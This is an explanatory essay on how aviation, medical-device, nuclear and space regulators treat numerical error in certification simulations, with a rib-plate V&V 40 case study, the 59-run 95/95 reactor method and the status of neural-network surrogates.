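Flutter is a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into a wing or tail and may break it. Applicants use analysis, supported by tests, to show that an aeroplane is free from flutter. According to Garcia, engineers use the doublet-lattice model as the standard aerodynamic method, which is much simpler than the Navier–Stokes equations, and correct it for effects it leaves out. Solving the full equations takes too much computation for this purpose.

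EASA accepts this known modelling error because other safeguards limit its consequences. In normal conditions, a large aeroplane must be free from flutter up to 1.15 times its design dive speed. Engineers measure the structure's natural vibrations on the ground. In flight tests, which Garcia calls the last safety net, pilots then increase the speed in small steps while instruments record how quickly vibrations die away.

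The need for new tests depends on how much the design has changed. If a company increases the weight of an aeroplane that has already passed its tests, the existing model may be enough. If it replaces a metal part with a composite one, engineers can learn little from the old bird-strike tests about how the new part breaks, and EASA expects more tests. One possible rule is to test again whenever the computed strain exceeds 80% of the allowable value. For helicopters, *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) proposes a structured process that also accounts for how much the simulation influences the decision.

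### One implant under V&V 40

The FDA published its final guidance on simulations of medical devices in November 2023. It builds on ASME's standard V&V 40 (2018), and its contents are FDA recommendations, not legal requirements. The process starts with three concepts:

- The question of interest is the specific question about the device that someone has to answer.
- The context of use is the role of the model in answering it, including what other evidence there is.
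- The model risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could cause.

In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) work through the process for a titanium plate that holds broken ribs together. The existing plate has eight holes, and they ask whether versions with ten or twelve would do worse in a standard bending test, in which two rollers support the plate and two others press on it.

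In the first context of use, the simulation is the only evidence, so its influence is high. A broken plate could injure the patient or require another operation, which Park and Lee rate as a medium consequence. In the second context, a company tests a new range of pre-bent plates and uses the simulation only to supplement the tests. The consequence is the same but the influence is medium, so the model can be held to a lower standard.

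Park and Lee then set goals for 23 factors. For mesh error they chose the middle of three levels, which requires results that settle as the mesh is refined but no estimate of the remaining error. The highest level in V&V 40's example scale requires that estimate, but no level requires a guaranteed bound. *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling using patient-specific cardiac modeling* points out that the standard leaves users to define their own levels.

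The mesh study used five element sizes. As the elements became smaller, the maximum stress fell by about 1.1%, 1.3% and 0.7%, then rose by 0.6%. These changes are small, but because the last one is an increase, the usual formula for the observed order of convergence has no solution on the three finest meshes.

The forces changed by at most 0.33%, but this is weak evidence. The study used a load of 50 newtons, and the plate starts to bend permanently at about 111 newtons, so the study didn't test the mesh under the loads that determine the plate's strength. If the 50 newtons were a fixed load, the supports would have to carry 50 newtons on any mesh, however inaccurate the stresses were.

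Park and Lee set the numerical uncertainty to zero in the V&V 20 formula and acknowledge that this may make the total uncertainty too small. One of their tests requires simulation and experiment to differ by no more than the total uncertainty. The bending strength failed, with a difference of 25.2 newton-millimetres against an uncertainty of 21.4, but it would have passed if they had included a numerical uncertainty of 0.9%. Such a criterion is easier to meet with a less accurate calculation, so it's a poor basis for approval.

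Park and Lee's other criterion, a difference of less than 5%, doesn't have this flaw. All the results met it, but the force at a displacement of 10 millimetres was 4.74% too low, and another 0.3% in the same direction would have put it over the limit. They also chose the friction between plate and rollers because it brought the simulation close to these same experiments. With half as much friction, the force would have been 9% too low. They left friction out of the input uncertainty, although it affected this result much more than the mesh affected the forces in their mesh study.

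The simulation predicted that extra holes would change the results by less than 0.2%. This is believable mainly because the added length lies outside the rollers, and the test standard already allows plates with the same cross-section but different lengths to count as one sample. Even so, Park and Lee say that the simulation could serve as stand-alone evidence, the role they gave it in the first context of use, only after physical tests of the longer plates.

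The predictions for the pre-bent plates were within about 7% of the measurements, which met the 10% limit. But every predicted stiffness and strength was too high. A percentage limit applies equally to overestimates and underestimates, even though overestimating strength is more dangerous for a patient.

A simulation can also play a smaller role, such as choosing which size of an implant to test. ASTM (2019) describes this use for the metal tray in an artificial knee, and ASME (2026) has published a worked example under V&V 40. In one comparison that ASTM cites, the computed stress was 6.8% too low at one point of the tray and 3.1% too high at another. If two sizes have their highest stress at different points, and the true stresses differ by less than about 10%, errors like these could reverse their order and lead the company to test the wrong size.

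The FDA recommends that every submission include some evidence about the program, the numerical error and how well the model matches reality, but it doesn't set a required level of accuracy. At the agency's 2024 seminar, an FDA adviser explained that even V&V 40 gives no number for a model's final credibility, so the decision often depends on a written justification. Companies can get the agency's comments on their plan before they do the work.

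### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor accident

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear power plant, the reactor can lose its cooling water. Under the US regulation 10 CFR 50.46, the operator must show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 1,204 °C (2,200 °F) in such an accident. The operator can do this using prescribed pessimistic assumptions, such as extra heat from the fuel. Since 1988, it can instead use realistic assumptions if it accounts for the uncertainties and shows with high probability that the temperature stays below the limit.

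"High probability" usually means the 95/95 criterion, under which the operator must have 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes lie below the calculated value. A common procedure for meeting it relies on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

1. Give each uncertain input, such as the reactor's power or the rate of heat transfer, a range and a probability distribution.
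2. Draw a random value for every input and simulate the accident. Do this 59 times.
3. Take the highest temperature from the 59 runs and compare it with the limit.

The number 59 comes from the same formula as the count of tests without a failure. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. All 59 runs stay below T with probability

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485.

There is therefore a probability of just over 95% that at least one run, and so the highest, reaches T or more. With 58 runs, the probability that they all stay below T is 0.051, which is slightly too high. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which makes the method attractive for large programs.

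The highest of 59 results can vary a lot from one set of runs to the next. An operator who wants a more stable value can run 93 simulations and use the second-highest result. Covering three quantities at once, such as the temperature and two measures of corrosion, takes 124 runs.

The guarantee concerns what the program would calculate, not what would happen in the reactor. Suppose the bar's weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The true peak stress is then below 0.545 in 95% of cases. With four elements, the computed peak stress never exceeds 0.4125, even for the heaviest bar. More runs would not raise it to 0.545, because the mesh error lowers every result.

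US rules deal with this error separately. Appendix K to the same part of the regulations requires operators to vary the time steps and the computational cells into which they divide the reactor, to show that the solution converges. Regulatory Guide 1.203 (2005), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 20-step development process. In one step, the developer checks whether the numerical solution converges, conserves the right quantities and stays stable in the intended use.

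Engineers also try to use similar mesh cells when simulating the plant and the experiments that validate the program. The difference between calculation and experiment then includes the mesh error. This is sensible, but it assumes the mesh error in a full-size reactor resembles the one in a smaller test rig.

The regulation also covers errors found after approval. If correcting one changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 28 °C (50 °F), the operator must report it within 30 days. Smaller corrections go into an annual report.

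NASA grades models on a scale from 0 to 4. In the first edition of its standard (2008), level 3 for verification required a formal estimate of the numerical error, and level 4 required small errors in all important features. Under the current edition, NASA-STD-7009B (2024), each programme still decides what is good enough for its purpose.

### Why authorities settle for estimates

| Rules | Legal force | What they ask about numerical error | What covers the rest |
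|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, CM-S-014 | proposed, not binding | refine the mesh or time step | tests, safety factor of 1.5 |
| FDA guidance with V&V 40 | recommendations | some evidence, at most an estimate | validation, case-by-case review |
| NRC, 10 CFR 50.46 | binding | convergence studies | experiments, 95/95 or pessimistic assumptions |
| NASA-STD-7009B | applies within NASA | evidence graded from 0 to 4 | each programme's own criteria |

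None of these rules requires a guaranteed bound, partly because nobody can supply one for many of the calculations that authorities review. No practical bounds exist for bird strikes, seats in a crash or turbulent flow. The rib plate has none either, because it bends permanently and rubs against the rollers. If authorities insisted on a bound, they would have to give up simulation for these problems and rely on a small number of tests.

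A bound on the mesh error would also not cover the other errors. In the rib-plate study, the choice of friction could change a result by about 20%, while refining the mesh changed the forces by less than 1%. Comparing a simulation with a physical test shows the combined effect of all the errors. *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* similarly describes the aim of V&V 40 as keeping numerical errors small enough not to corrupt the results.

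These are good reasons not to require bounds everywhere, but they are weaker for routine stress analysis. Many strength calculations assume a linear elastic structure, for which equilibrated stresses can provide a bound from a single mesh. Authorities could reasonably ask for such a bound when the calculation replaces a test and the margin is small. The argument from experience also weakens as companies test less, because past safety factors worked together with past amounts of testing and may not be enough with less.

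### Learned models in the file

A neural network can produce numbers for the certification file, as when a surrogate model replaces a finite element program during design, or it can run inside the finished product. Most of the new rules on artificial intelligence focus on the second case.

The FDA guidance on simulations does not cover standalone machine learning. The FDA gives a network trained on the results of a physical simulation as an example of a hybrid model. For such models, FDA staff advise companies to separate the physical and learned parts as far as possible, apply the guidance to the physical part, use other FDA resources for the learned part, and discuss the plan with the agency early.

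For an implant, the company would first justify its finite element model and then show how closely the network reproduces it. The two errors add up, so if the finite element model is within 5% of reality and the network is within 5% of the model, the network's answer could be off by about 10%.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on using artificial intelligence to support regulatory decisions about drugs. It proposes seven steps, beginning with the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk, as in V&V 40. However, the evidence comes mainly from data quality and the model's performance on cases not used in training.

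In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model may operate, show that the data cover them, and detect inputs outside them. It also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. This is stricter in form than anything in CM-S-014 on mesh error, but the bounds are statistical and often too loose to be useful for large networks.

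In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for artificial intelligence in aviation. Garcia mentions both the concept paper and this proposal in connection with surrogate models, again under future developments. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began joint work on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. The standard would suit a network that runs on board, such as Airbus's network for braking distances, better than a surrogate that helps to calculate stresses in an office.

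EASA also funded a research project, *MODEL-SI* (2024), on simulation for electric aircraft that take off vertically. ZHAW's *Digital Transformation* describes how the Swiss university built a flight model from simple physics and improved its aerodynamics with neural networks and a statistical method that combines results of different accuracy. The project explored what such models could contribute to certification, but it didn't make them an accepted form of evidence.

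ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee covers the verification and validation of machine learning. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles that advise developers to start from existing nuclear standards and to plan for the failure of any machine-learned component.

A surrogate could run 100,000 accident cases instead of 59, which would determine the surrogate's own 95% level very precisely. If the surrogate's temperatures were too low, that level would also be too low, however many cases were run. Under 10 CFR 50.46, the surrogate would presumably count as part of the calculation method, so the operator would have to account for its error as well.

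### Does any approved product rely on one?

No large aeroplane is publicly known to have a structural approval that depends on a learned surrogate. One could exist, since companies rarely publish their approval files, but the absence of known cases is consistent with Garcia's description of such models as a future development.

Medicine has closer examples. HeartFlow's software simulates blood flow from a heart scan to calculate how much a narrowed artery reduces the blood pressure downstream, and doctors use the result to decide on treatment. It came up at the FDA seminar as a case in which the calculation itself is the product. In 2022, the FDA cleared Keya Medical's DEEPVESSEL FFR, which estimates the same pressure reduction with a neural network instead.

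Doctors can measure this ratio by passing a thin wire with a pressure sensor into the artery, so a company can compare the network with measurements from many patients instead of showing that it solves the flow equations. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators can't collect comparable evidence, because they would have to break a few hundred wings or stage real accidents.

### Too strict or too loose?

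Manufacturers have practical reasons to want more freedom. *Verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of finite element analysis results* reports that South Korea requires 20 mechanical tests for a type of spinal screw, and that materials alone cost about $1,000 per test. This is expensive for a small company, especially if a failure means starting again. A surrogate could compare many variants at almost no cost, but the company has no clear instructions for justifying the surrogate's answers.

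The comparison with testing can also seem unfair. Park and Lee had to consider 23 factors for their simulation, while the experiments behind it had four usable specimens from one laboratory. A test includes the real material and the real contact, but four specimens show little about how much the product varies.

The complaint is less convincing when a surrogate only helps choose what to test, because V&V 40 already allows less evidence for a model with little influence on the decision. If the surrogate is the only evidence, it is reasonable to demand more support for it, because its error for the particular design may differ from its average error.

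There is also a good case that the rules are too loose, even for classical programs. Applicants largely define their own levels of rigour, and CM-S-014 sets no maximum for the mesh error. EASA notes that users of common commercial software normally leave its verification to the developer. Hatton's nine seismic packages were also in professional use, and their results differed by around 100%. The rib-plate study followed a recognised standard and still assumed the numerical error was zero.

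The two complaints are compatible. The rules give classical simulations a clear route to approval but don't require a limit on the numerical error, while surrogates often have a measurable error but no clear route. The method for aircraft seats suggests that authorities could treat both alike by lowering the permitted limit according to the error.

If a part can carry a stress of 0.6 and a program's results may be up to 10% too low, the authority could accept computed stresses of up to 0.54. For a network whose results may be up to 25% too low, the limit would be 0.45. The authority could then allow a less accurate method, but the manufacturer would have to make the part heavier. The 10% and 25% figures would have to hold for the new design as well as for the cases already tested, which is easier to justify with a proved bound than with a record of past errors.
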